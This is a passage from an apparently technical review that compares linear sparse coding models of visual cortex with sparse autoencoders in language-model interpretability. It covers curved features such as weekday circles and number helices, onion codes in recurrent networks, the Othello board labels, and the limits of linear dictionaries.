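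Bornschein and colleagues give a similar reason why most sparse coding models combined atoms by adding them for so long. Researchers had known of other ways to combine atoms for years, but fitting such models to images on a useful scale was too hard until training methods improved. The linear model therefore lasted partly because it was convenient, and it lost that advantage once large nonlinear networks became easy to train.

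Labels can't fully explain the success of deep networks. Bowren and colleagues point to work from 2021 in which networks trained without labels also captured aspects of the pathway for object recognition. But these networks differ from a sparse dictionary in depth, nonlinearity, amount of data and training objective, so we can't tell from their better predictions how much each difference contributed. The comparisons by Bornschein and colleagues and by Sinz and Bethge are more informative about linearity because they changed only one component of the model.

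Some vision researchers kept using sparse coding. Bowren and colleagues chose it over a generative network, a type of model that can now produce or complete whole images, because sparse coding let them vary the sparsity of a single stage while holding the earlier stages constant. Olshausen continued to combine sparse coding with other methods. The titles in his list of *Publications* describe a "sparse manifold transform" (2018), a combination of sparse coding with a mathematical description of image transformations (2022), and a system that uses sparse coding as the front end of a network for splitting scenes into their factors (2024).

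## What linear sparse coding still does well in vision, and whether the lesson carries over

Vision scientists no longer treat a single linear dictionary as a theory of visual processing, but they still get good results from models that contain one. In these models, the atoms combine by addition, and the nonlinearity is in the step that finds the coefficients or in later layers. Interpretability researchers have adopted mainly the linear part, so whether the lesson carries over depends on which part accounts for the success.

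### Nonlinear responses from a linear dictionary

Many V1 cells respond less to a bar once it grows longer than their receptive field (end-stopping), and less to a grating when it spreads into the surrounding area (surround suppression). A filter that matches the measured receptive field can't reproduce either effect, even with a threshold added. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, showed that a sparse coding model with a linear decoder produces both effects and several others.

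Their model finds the coefficients through competition between units, one for each atom. Unit $i$ has an internal state $u_i$, which changes over time according to

$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

Its coefficient $z_i$ is $u_i - \lambda$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The term $d_i \cdot x$ measures how well the atom matches the image, and $\tau$ sets the speed. Through the sum, every active unit inhibits unit $i$ in proportion to the overlap between their atoms (or excites it, if the overlap is negative). Once the states stop changing, the coefficients minimise the squared error plus a penalty on their total size, much as in the 1996 model. If the atoms were all perpendicular, the sum would vanish and each unit would be a plain filter with a threshold.

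The three-atom example from the beginning of this report can show end-stopping. Let $d_1$ be a short bar, $d_2$ a second short bar that continues the first, and $d_3$ the long bar that covers both. The overlap between $d_1$ and $d_3$ is 0.71. With a negligible penalty, the units settle as follows:

| Stimulus | Match with $d_1$ | Inhibition from $d_3$ | Response of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First short bar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
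| Bar reaching halfway along the second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long bar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second short bar alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If unit 1 were mapped with small spots of light, it would respond only to spots along the first bar. But adding light along the second bar can silence it, because the long-bar atom then describes the whole stimulus with less total activity. In this small example, a filter with a negative weight along the second bar would behave the same way. In a full dictionary, the inhibition comes from whichever atoms are active, so it varies with the stimulus in ways that no single filter can reproduce.

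Zhu and Rozell learned a dictionary from natural scenes, set the model's parameters once, and repeated physiologists' experiments on 72 of its units. As a bar lengthened, the direct drive to an end-stopped unit levelled off while the inhibition kept growing, mostly from units whose atoms lay along the same line. Most of the effects they tested went in the right direction, but several were weaker than in real cells:

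| Measure | Recorded cells | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred grating size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Response after adding a perpendicular grating, relative to the first grating alone (low contrast) | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| The same at high contrast | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Largest response with a surround, relative to no surround (high contrast) | 1.44 | 1.15 |

The model also doesn't limit how strongly a unit can respond to high contrast, which may explain part of the gap. The strength of surround suppression varied realistically across units only because the simulation gave them about a thirtieth of a second to respond to each image. When Zhu and Rozell let the units settle completely, far too many became silent. So the sparse coding objective produces surround suppression, but its exact solution fits the cells worse than the approximate solution reached by stopping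 early. *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects* extends the work from gratings to natural scenes.

Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, objected that this mechanism covers only a small part of the evidence. Units compete only if their atoms overlap, whereas most experiments use stimuli that extend far beyond that range. Their own model describes two neighbouring patches, $x_u$ and $x_v$, together:

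$$x_u = D(a_u + C a_v), \qquad x_v = D(a_v + C^\top a_u)$$

$D$ is an ordinary dictionary, $a_u$ and $a_v$ are the codes of the two patches, and the matrix $C$ records which features tend to occur together, such as two stretches of the same edge. The model reproduces several effects of distant surroundings. It is still a linear dictionary, since each coefficient multiplies a fixed pattern that now covers both patches. A linear model can therefore capture some of the dependence between coefficients by building it into the atoms.

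Both models require linearity only in the decoder, so real images don't have to form by addition. Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum, each unit inhibits another by its coefficient times the overlap between their atoms.

### Predicting cells, explaining colours and removing noise

Sparse coding has also helped predict the responses of individual neurons. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, fitted a small network to each of about 1,400 V1 neurons in two macaques. The monkeys had viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns made of bars, curves, corners and crosses. Each network's first layer had 24 fixed filters, either from sparse coding of natural scenes or from a set of Gabor wavelets, the striped patches that researchers traditionally use to describe simple cells.

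In one monkey, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.453 with the sparse-coding filters and 0.377 with the Gabor wavelets. The best network that learned its own filters reached 0.448, with twice as many adjustable parameters. In the other monkey, the sparse-coding filters led by 0.488 to 0.387 on neurons that preferred complex patterns, but only by 0.588 to 0.544 on neurons that responded well to simple bars or edges. Using fixed filters in the first layer also reduced the amount of data needed, but Gabor wavelets reduced it nearly as much, so this benefit doesn't come from sparse coding.

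After applying the filters, the network applies a threshold, keeps the largest responses in each neighbourhood, and takes a weighted sum. The result therefore supports the learned filters as part of a nonlinear model, but not a linear account of the cells.

Changing what an animal sees provides another test of sparse coding. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal visual experience during development. In every case, the models' receptive fields changed in much the same way as those of real animals. This is stronger evidence for sparse coding than a resemblance under normal conditions, but all three models did about equally well, so we can't tell from these results which of them is right.

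Sparse coding has had a recent success with colour. In the 19th century, Ewald Hering argued that red, green, blue and yellow are elementary, and that no colour looks both reddish and greenish or both bluish and yellowish. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, simulated the responses of the eye's three types of cone to more than 200 million pixels from 503 photographs. They removed the correlations between the cone signals and fitted dictionaries of four to eight atoms, allowing only positive coefficients. With six atoms, the learned atoms corresponded to red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Rotating them away from the learned hues made the code less efficient.

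The red and green atoms don't point in exactly opposite directions, so the atoms alone don't explain why red and green exclude each other. If each coefficient is the match between a colour and an atom, with negative values set to zero, some colours activate both red and green. Sparse inference never uses both, because the two atoms partly cancel and other atoms can represent the same colour with a smaller sparsity penalty. Hering's opposites therefore depend on a linear decoder combined with nonlinear inference.

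The choice of six atoms calls for some caution, because with seven the black atom splits into a brown and a dark purple one, and with eight a violet atom appears. Belsten and colleagues single out six because it matches Hering's colours and is the only size they tried that gives three pairs of opposites. Researchers also disagree about whether these hues have any special status in perception. The model treats each pixel on its own, and Belsten and colleagues expect that separating an object's colour from its shape will take models with several stages.

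Linear dictionaries are also useful for removing noise from images. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in signal processing were developing sparse dictionaries at about the same time as vision scientists. Suppose a patch has $n$ pixels and a camera adds independent noise to each. The noise spreads evenly over all $n$ directions, but the clean patch lies close to a combination of $k$ atoms. Projecting the noisy patch onto those atoms keeps most of the image and only $k/n$ of the noise energy. With 8 atoms and 64 pixels, an eighth of the noise energy remains. In practice somewhat more remains, because the noise also influences which atoms the method picks. This works even if light did not combine the parts of the scene by addition.

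Denoising treats whatever the atoms fail to reproduce as noise and discards it. Doing the same with a neural network would be risky. Its activations contain no camera noise, so the reconstruction error consists of things the network computed, and some of them may matter to later layers.

### Why the same thing might happen in interpretability

In both fields, researchers found recognisable atoms early and took them as a sign that the method was finding something real. Measurements of the dependence between coefficients came later. In vision, ten years passed between Olshausen and Field's edge-like atoms and Bethge's finding that such atoms reduce redundancy only slightly more than random ones do. In interpretability, the gap was about two years, from Bricken and colleagues' interpretable atoms in 2023 to *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which showed that activations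 violate an independence assumption built into SAEs.

Recognisable atoms may be weaker evidence in interpretability than they were in vision. Olshausen and Field could compare theirs with recordings from cells, but interpretability researchers often have a language model label the atoms and score how well the labels fit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained networks from random ones.

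One lesson that carries over from vision to neural networks concerns the sparsity penalty, not linearity. The usual penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, so it shrinks large coefficients as well as removing small ones. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) kept the linear decoder and compared this penalty with others that come closer to counting the active atoms. At the same level of sparsity, the usual penalty required ten times as many atoms to reconstruct images as well as the best alternative. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers found the same shrinkage in SAEs in 2024, although statisticians had described it in 1996. Many newer SAEs use other rules, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

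Lubana and colleagues think that interpretability needs a change similar to one in neuroscience. When neuroscientists began to analyse whole populations of neurons, they often found that the activity lay on curved manifolds. Some then called for abandoning the idea that the brain computes with independent units that each have one meaning, and turned to methods designed around the behaviour they wanted to explain.

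### Why it might not

The analogy between vision and neural networks is weakest where linear sparse coding failed because of how images form. Bornschein and colleagues studied one such case, occlusion, which comes from the way light travels. A transformer's layers have no equivalent because they add their outputs together. The network's features may still not add, but occlusion is not a reason to expect that.

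Shared contrast, which caused much of the dependence between image coefficients, may also be less of a problem in transformers. Most transformers already rescale an activation before passing it to a layer, which is very similar to divisive normalisation. If researchers fit an SAE to activations before this rescaling, a common scale can still make the SAE's coefficients depend on each other, but they can apply the network's own rescaling first.

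Researchers can also measure networks far more thoroughly than brains. Olah notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that they can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and that they know every connection weight. Artificial networks therefore have no equivalent of the unsampled neurons that made up much of Olshausen's 85%. Olah puts human V1 at about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of one well-known vision network have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study individually. Different laboratories can also study exactly the same network.

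Interventions are also easier in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into a running model by replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus the exact error, so the model computes the same thing as before unless someone changes a coefficient. A researcher can then alter one coefficient and attribute any change in the output to it. Hunt and colleagues' comparison was about as close as vision science came to this, and it relied on animals that had grown up with abnormal vision.

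The two fields also apply dictionaries to different things. Vision scientists modelled images to explain neurons, so a dictionary could describe images well and still be wrong about the brain. Interpretability researchers model the network's activations themselves, so a mismatch between a dictionary and the physics of light has no direct bearing on SAEs. They do, though, lack independent recordings to compare the atoms with. Interventions can partly make up for this, but only if researchers use them to test the atoms and not only to illustrate them.

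On balance, the record of linear sparse coding in vision is a better guide to what counts as evidence than to whether neural networks are linear, for which it is a poor guide. The reasons for distrusting good-looking dictionary atoms apply wherever the data come from.

### Vision's four tests, applied to activations

Researchers can run all four of the tests from vision science (independence, addition, prediction and depth) on neural network activations. They have run some version of each, though the independence and depth versions are incomplete.

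**Independence.** *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that ICA explicitly enforces independence, whereas sparse coding asks only for few active coefficients. But the usual penalty still contains an assumption of independence. If one reads it as a statement about probabilities, a code has probability proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots)} = e^{-\lambda|z_1|} \times e^{-\lambda|z_2|} \times \dots$$

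and a product of separate factors means independent coefficients. Belsten and colleagues acknowledge that their colour model violates this, since red and green exclude each other.

Lubana and colleagues apply the same reasoning to positions in a text. SAE training sums the sparsity penalty over positions, which amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent and equally sparse on average. In two language models, they found that the activations at the preceding 500 positions could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. For comparison, 500 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12%. The activations also filled more dimensions as a text went on, so a fixed number of active atoms may become too few.

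Their remedy splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a new part, and asks only the new part to be sparse and independent over time. This resembles the adaptation to recent contrast that worked for Sinz and Bethge. But the original test in vision measured dependence between coefficients within a single patch. The equivalent test for an SAE would measure how strongly its coefficients depend on each other at one position, and compare the result with that of a random dictionary. The multi-information formula doesn't transfer directly, because an SAE has many more coefficients than the activation has dimensions, but researchers could still measure the dependence between pairs of coefficients.

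Klindt and colleagues' elephant and pink ball were a small test of whether a network represents a combination by adding vectors for its parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) went further in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, with a theorem and measurements on several families of vision models. Suppose images vary in ten yes-or-no properties, which gives 1,024 combinations. A linear classifier for each property might learn from only 11 of them, a starting combination and the ten that differ from it in one property. Uselis and colleagues prove that if such classifiers always get all 1,024 right, and give the same probabilities whichever training set of this kind they learn from, then each of the network's vectors must be a sum of one part per property. The directions of change for different properties must also be perpendicular.

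In the models that Uselis and colleagues measured, the vectors split only partly into such sums. Models with more of this structure also did better on unfamiliar combinations. The theorem's generality is limited because it assumes linear classifiers. Uselis and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible classifier could make almost any network appear to handle new combinations. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with nonlinear maps. The properties that Uselis and colleagues use also leave out which attribute belongs to which object.

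Researchers have run similar tests on language. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) lists several measures of how close a phrase's vector is to the sum of its words' vectors. It also notes that some phrases, such as "hot dog", don't mean the sum of their parts. A network that represents such a phrase correctly should fail the test, so a failure sometimes reflects the phrase's meaning rather than a fault in the linear approximation.

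Researchers routinely test a dictionary's predictions in neural networks by replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how the output changes. This test is stricter than its counterpart in vision, where ongoing brain activity accounts for part of the response. In a network that runs without randomness, any change in the output comes from the dictionary's error.

**Depth** is the hardest test to transfer, because a network already has nonlinear steps between its layers. Researchers often fit a separate dictionary to each layer, but that doesn't show whether a deeper model would describe any one layer better. Lubana and colleagues cite recent SAEs designed to capture hierarchies of features. Klindt and colleagues report that SAEs with more layers in the encoder recover codes better and give more interpretable results. The decoder is still linear, so the gain comes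 from better inference, as in Zhu and Rozell's model.

A closer equivalent of vision's later models would have a nonlinear decoder, which could, for example, turn a single angle into the two coordinates of a point on a circle. Whether such a decoder would be worth the effort depends on how often networks store features in such forms and whether they use those forms.

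## Nonlinear features found in networks, and whether networks use them

Researchers have found circles, spirals and stranger shapes in the activations of trained networks. How much of a problem these are for linear dictionaries depends on how common they are, and on whether they prevent activations from being described as sums of features or only require features with more than one dimension. It also depends on whether the network computes with them. Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples showed that activations can contain a shape that later layers don't use, so the most important evidence comes from experiments that change the shape and observe the output.

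### Circles of weekdays and months

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so finding a feature that occupies a plane is weak evidence that it is a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they may vary independently. A set of directions for dog breeds would fail because only one breed is active at a time.

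Real features rarely pass or fail exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the number of bits of information that one part gives about the other, at the rotation that makes this number smallest. The second is the largest share of active cases that a narrow band around a straight line can contain. This share is high when one part is often absent.

Researchers sorted the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters of similar directions and scored what each cluster reconstructs. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. On the first score, a low value means that a cluster splits into simpler parts. The weekday cluster scored 0.95 bits in the plane that shows its circle, but *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, points out that most clusters scored below 0.2, so most do split.

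GPT-2 has these circles but can hardly do calendar arithmetic, so Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to another day, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and ran the rest of the model. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

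They also moved the point to positions that no real prompt produces, including inside the circle. Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell on the side of Monday nearer to Tuesday, the kind of continuity Olah had suggested looking for. In the GPT-2 clusters, distance from the centre seemed to express how strongly the feature was present, as Olah's scaling condition requires. Engels and colleagues agree that such features are linear in the sense that they fill a linear subspace, but they object to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

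### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They describe the activation at a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = a\,c_0 + \sum_{T} \left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) c_T + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) c'_T\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first term is a straight line and the others are circles, which together make a generalised helix. The vectors $c$ are the same for every number, so the helix is still a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors, as a linear dictionary assumes, and only the coefficients depend nonlinearly on $a$. But most of the coefficients are nonzero for most numbers, so the code isn't sparse, and none of the nine vectors stands for a particular number.

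The circles may make arithmetic more accurate. On the line alone, 46 and 47 are only 1% of the range apart, so a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, and on the one with period 2 they are opposite. 47 and 57 share a position on both of these circles, but they have different positions on the line and on the circle with the longer period.

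To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at one number with the fitted helix for another. They measured how far this raised the model's score for the new answer, and compared it with inserting the full activation or its nine main directions of variation:

| Task | Full activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
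| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did well on addition and subtraction. On the other three tasks it did worse than the nine main directions, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which answers Sutter and colleagues' worry that a flexible enough nonlinear map will succeed on anything.

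Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles. With period 10, the number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

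This step can't be linear, because the coordinates of the new angle involve products:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

A dictionary could describe the helices before and after this step, but not the step itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses such identities, but they couldn't isolate the calculation.

Similar curves appear outside arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place. The model represents the count along a curve that ripples through several dimensions, and many attention heads each contribute part of the curvature. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B, in which two components rotate as the count grows and a third rises almost steadily.

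### Whether the month circle does the arithmetic

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. It does not get the answer by turning halfway round its circle of months.

They first located the step that combines the month with the number of months to add, which happens in layer 18 at the end of the prompt. The circle is present at the word "August" throughout the model, but they couldn't reliably find a circle at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. They then took the part of the activation that carries the result and inserted it into a plain addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model produced the expected sum, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), and it never produced a month. It also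 gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. In the reverse experiment, inserting the result of $6 + 8$ into a question about months made the model answer "February".

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. If the model added by moving around a circle of months, there would be no obvious reason for passing December to be so much harder. Even for questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the researchers could recover the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

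These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the weekday or month itself and mostly saw effects in early layers. Moving the point from August to October shows that later layers read the month from that plane. But the same move could work even if the months were in scrambled order on the plane, so it doesn't show that the model uses their circular order to add, and the circle may only store the month.

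This doesn't show that one-dimensional features are enough, because the shared addition mechanism also has circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers through these circles, though they had to make the signal ten times its normal size. They studied only one model, which Engels and colleagues did not intervene on, and they haven't explained how it turns 14 into February.

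### Position coded by size

The clearest violation of Olah's conditions comes from much smaller networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to read and then repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The network has to hold the whole sequence in one vector. In the smallest networks, the gates that let in new input close gradually, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the one before.

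Suppose each scale is a tenth of the previous one. The sequence c, a, b then becomes

$$h = v_c + 0.1\,v_a + 0.01\,v_b$$

The output step picks the largest component, c. The network receives c as its next input and removes it from the vector, which leaves component a as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

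In this simplified version, the vector is still a weighted sum, and a dictionary with one atom per symbol would reproduce it exactly. But the coefficients would be misleading, because their size encodes where a symbol occurs rather than how strongly it is present. The sequence c, a, c gives $1.01\,v_c + 0.1\,v_a$. Each digit of 1.01 marks a position, so the coefficient means that c comes first and third, not that c is slightly more present than usual.

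To test this account, they replaced a symbol in the stored sequence by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled for its position. They compared this with swapping linear subspaces that stood for either single positions or pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each intervention made the network output the intended sequence:

| Units in the network | Single positions | Neighbouring pairs | Onion |
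|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion intervention works in the two smallest networks. Giving each symbol in each position its own direction would take 270 directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. With enough units, the networks learn linear subspaces instead. The onion intervention works on those networks too, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on an onion.

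Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, since large language models also have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they didn't test this. One reason to doubt it is that a network can only read an onion's contents in order. Another is that a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one.

The length of a vector seems to carry useful information in transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes of direction with equally large changes of length in Pythia language models. Small changes of direction damaged next-word prediction up to 42.9 times as much as small changes of length, but changing length did more harm to subject-verb agreement when the changes were larger. These results fall well short of showing that length determines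 which thing a vector represents, the way it does in an onion representation.

### An apparent nonlinearity in Othello

Researchers can also mistake a linear feature for a nonlinear one. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that its activations contain the state of the board, and that nonlinear classifiers recover that state better than linear ones. This seemed to be good evidence that the representation was nonlinear.

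In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. This raised the accuracy of linear classifiers from 62–75% to 99%. Nonlinear classifiers had reached up to 98.7% with the old labels. With the new labels, linear classifiers reached 90.9% even at the first layer tested. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures.

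The labels matter because a piece's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The piece is black when $m t = 1$ and white when $m t = -1$. Even if the network represents both $m$ and $t$ perfectly as directions, no weighted sum of them separates black from white, because a piece is black whenever the two are equal. A nonlinear classifier can learn to multiply them, so its success shows only that the colour can be computed from the activation.

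Interventions support the new labels. Nanda and colleagues changed a piece's owner by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the earlier nonlinear method. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. However, the board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions, because late in the game the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

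So an apparent nonlinearity may disappear once researchers find the right feature, but the freedom to redefine features can also make the linear hypothesis impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. In OthelloGPT, at least, researchers had independent reasons to prefer the new labels, from both the interventions and the attention heads.

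The same ambiguity affects the curved features, since whether it is Tuesday can be a linear feature even if the days of the week lie on a circle. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) explains how researchers reached opposite conclusions about the way networks represent the sizes of numbers. The scale is logarithmic overall, but over short ranges it is close enough to a straight line for linear classifiers to work.

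### How the cases add up

Lee and colleagues list eleven papers with evidence for linear representations and six with counterexamples. The supporting cases include sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. Four of the six counterexamples are circles or spirals in language models, including the circle of weekdays and the number helix. The fifth is the onion, found only in recurrent networks, and the sixth is an arrangement the survey calls "centroid affinity", found in a vision model and GPT-2 Large. Most of these counterexamples therefore require features with more than one dimension, but those features can still be added together.

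The number of papers on each kind of feature is weak evidence of how many a network has, since researchers choose which features to study. Unsupervised searches are somewhat more informative. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed most of them. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) used a different method on one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5. Most of the features it found needed very few dimensions, but a long tail needed more. This pattern appeared only when training favoured simple features. Another version of the method found features with consistently many dimensions, so the count of each kind depends partly on what the method is trained to favour.

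Lee and colleagues turn their demand that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset into a definition. A feature $y$ is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a dataset $D$, if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\ell$ measures the error in reading off the feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the error researchers decide in advance to tolerate. This condition covers only whether the representation exists. The separate claim that the model uses it requires that changing the representation changes the output in the corresponding way.

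The definition permits features with several coordinates. If $y$ is the pair of coordinates of a weekday on its circle, then the map that Engels and colleagues fitted is such a $W$, and the circle counts as linearly represented. So does the number helix. The onion is different, because linear classifiers couldn't recover the stored sequence from the small networks. The dispute over weekdays is then mostly about whether the feature is "Tuesday", "day of the week" or a pair of coordinates, and the network's activations are the same in each case.

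### Common facts and rare ones

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations between facts are linear and others aren't. They looked at relations such as the one from a country to its largest city. If $s$ is the model's vector for the country in a middle layer, and $o$ is its final vector when it is about to name the city, the relation is linear to the extent that

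$$o \approx W s + b$$

with the same $W$ and $b$ for every country. This is a stronger kind of linearity than having a direction for each country, since it replaces the computation of many layers with a single linear map. They estimated the map from eight examples per relation. They then used it to edit the vector for one subject and checked how often the model gave another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

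Success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the two terms occurred together in the training data, across relations and stages of training. The edits worked over 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which had checkpoints available from training, this held even early in training if the pairs were common enough.

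Models are also most accurate on frequent facts, so it is hard to separate linearity from accuracy. The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model answers these questions. Each star may still have its own direction, with only the step from star to constellation nonlinear.

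The correlation doesn't prove that frequency causes linearity, as Lee and colleagues note. But researchers have often tested the linear hypothesis on things that are common in training data, such as capital cities, while many of the features that dictionaries still miss are probably rare. If rare facts are less likely to have linear relations, the successes so far may make networks look more linear than they are.

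## What a linear dictionary does with a curved feature

With enough atoms, a linear dictionary can reproduce a curve to any desired accuracy, even though no single atom represents the whole curve. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can find the curve afterwards, and on the drawbacks of using a method that looks for it directly.

### Points on a circle

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, and a dictionary of $n$ atoms of length 1 spaced evenly around the same circle. Suppose first that only one atom may be active at a time. The best atom for a point is the nearest one. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the best coefficient is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. No point is farther than $a = \pi/n$ from its nearest atom, and all angles up to $a$ are equally common, so the average squared error is

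$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} \sin^2\varphi \; d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a}$$

Every point has a squared length of 1, so this is also the share of the variance the dictionary misses. It is about 6.5% for seven atoms and 0.8% for twenty. For large $n$ it is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter.

If two neighbouring atoms can be active at once, any point between them is a sum of the two with positive coefficients, so the error is zero. This is true for twenty atoms, seven or even three, and for any rotation of the whole set. We therefore can't tell from a perfect reconstruction how many atoms there should be, where they should point, or even whether the network divides the circle into pieces.

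The usual sparsity penalty does have a preference, because it adds up the coefficients. With two neighbouring atoms active, the coefficients add up to $\tan(a)/a$ on average:

| Atoms | Variance missed with one active | Variance missed with two active | Average sum of the two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 6.5% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0 | 1.01 |

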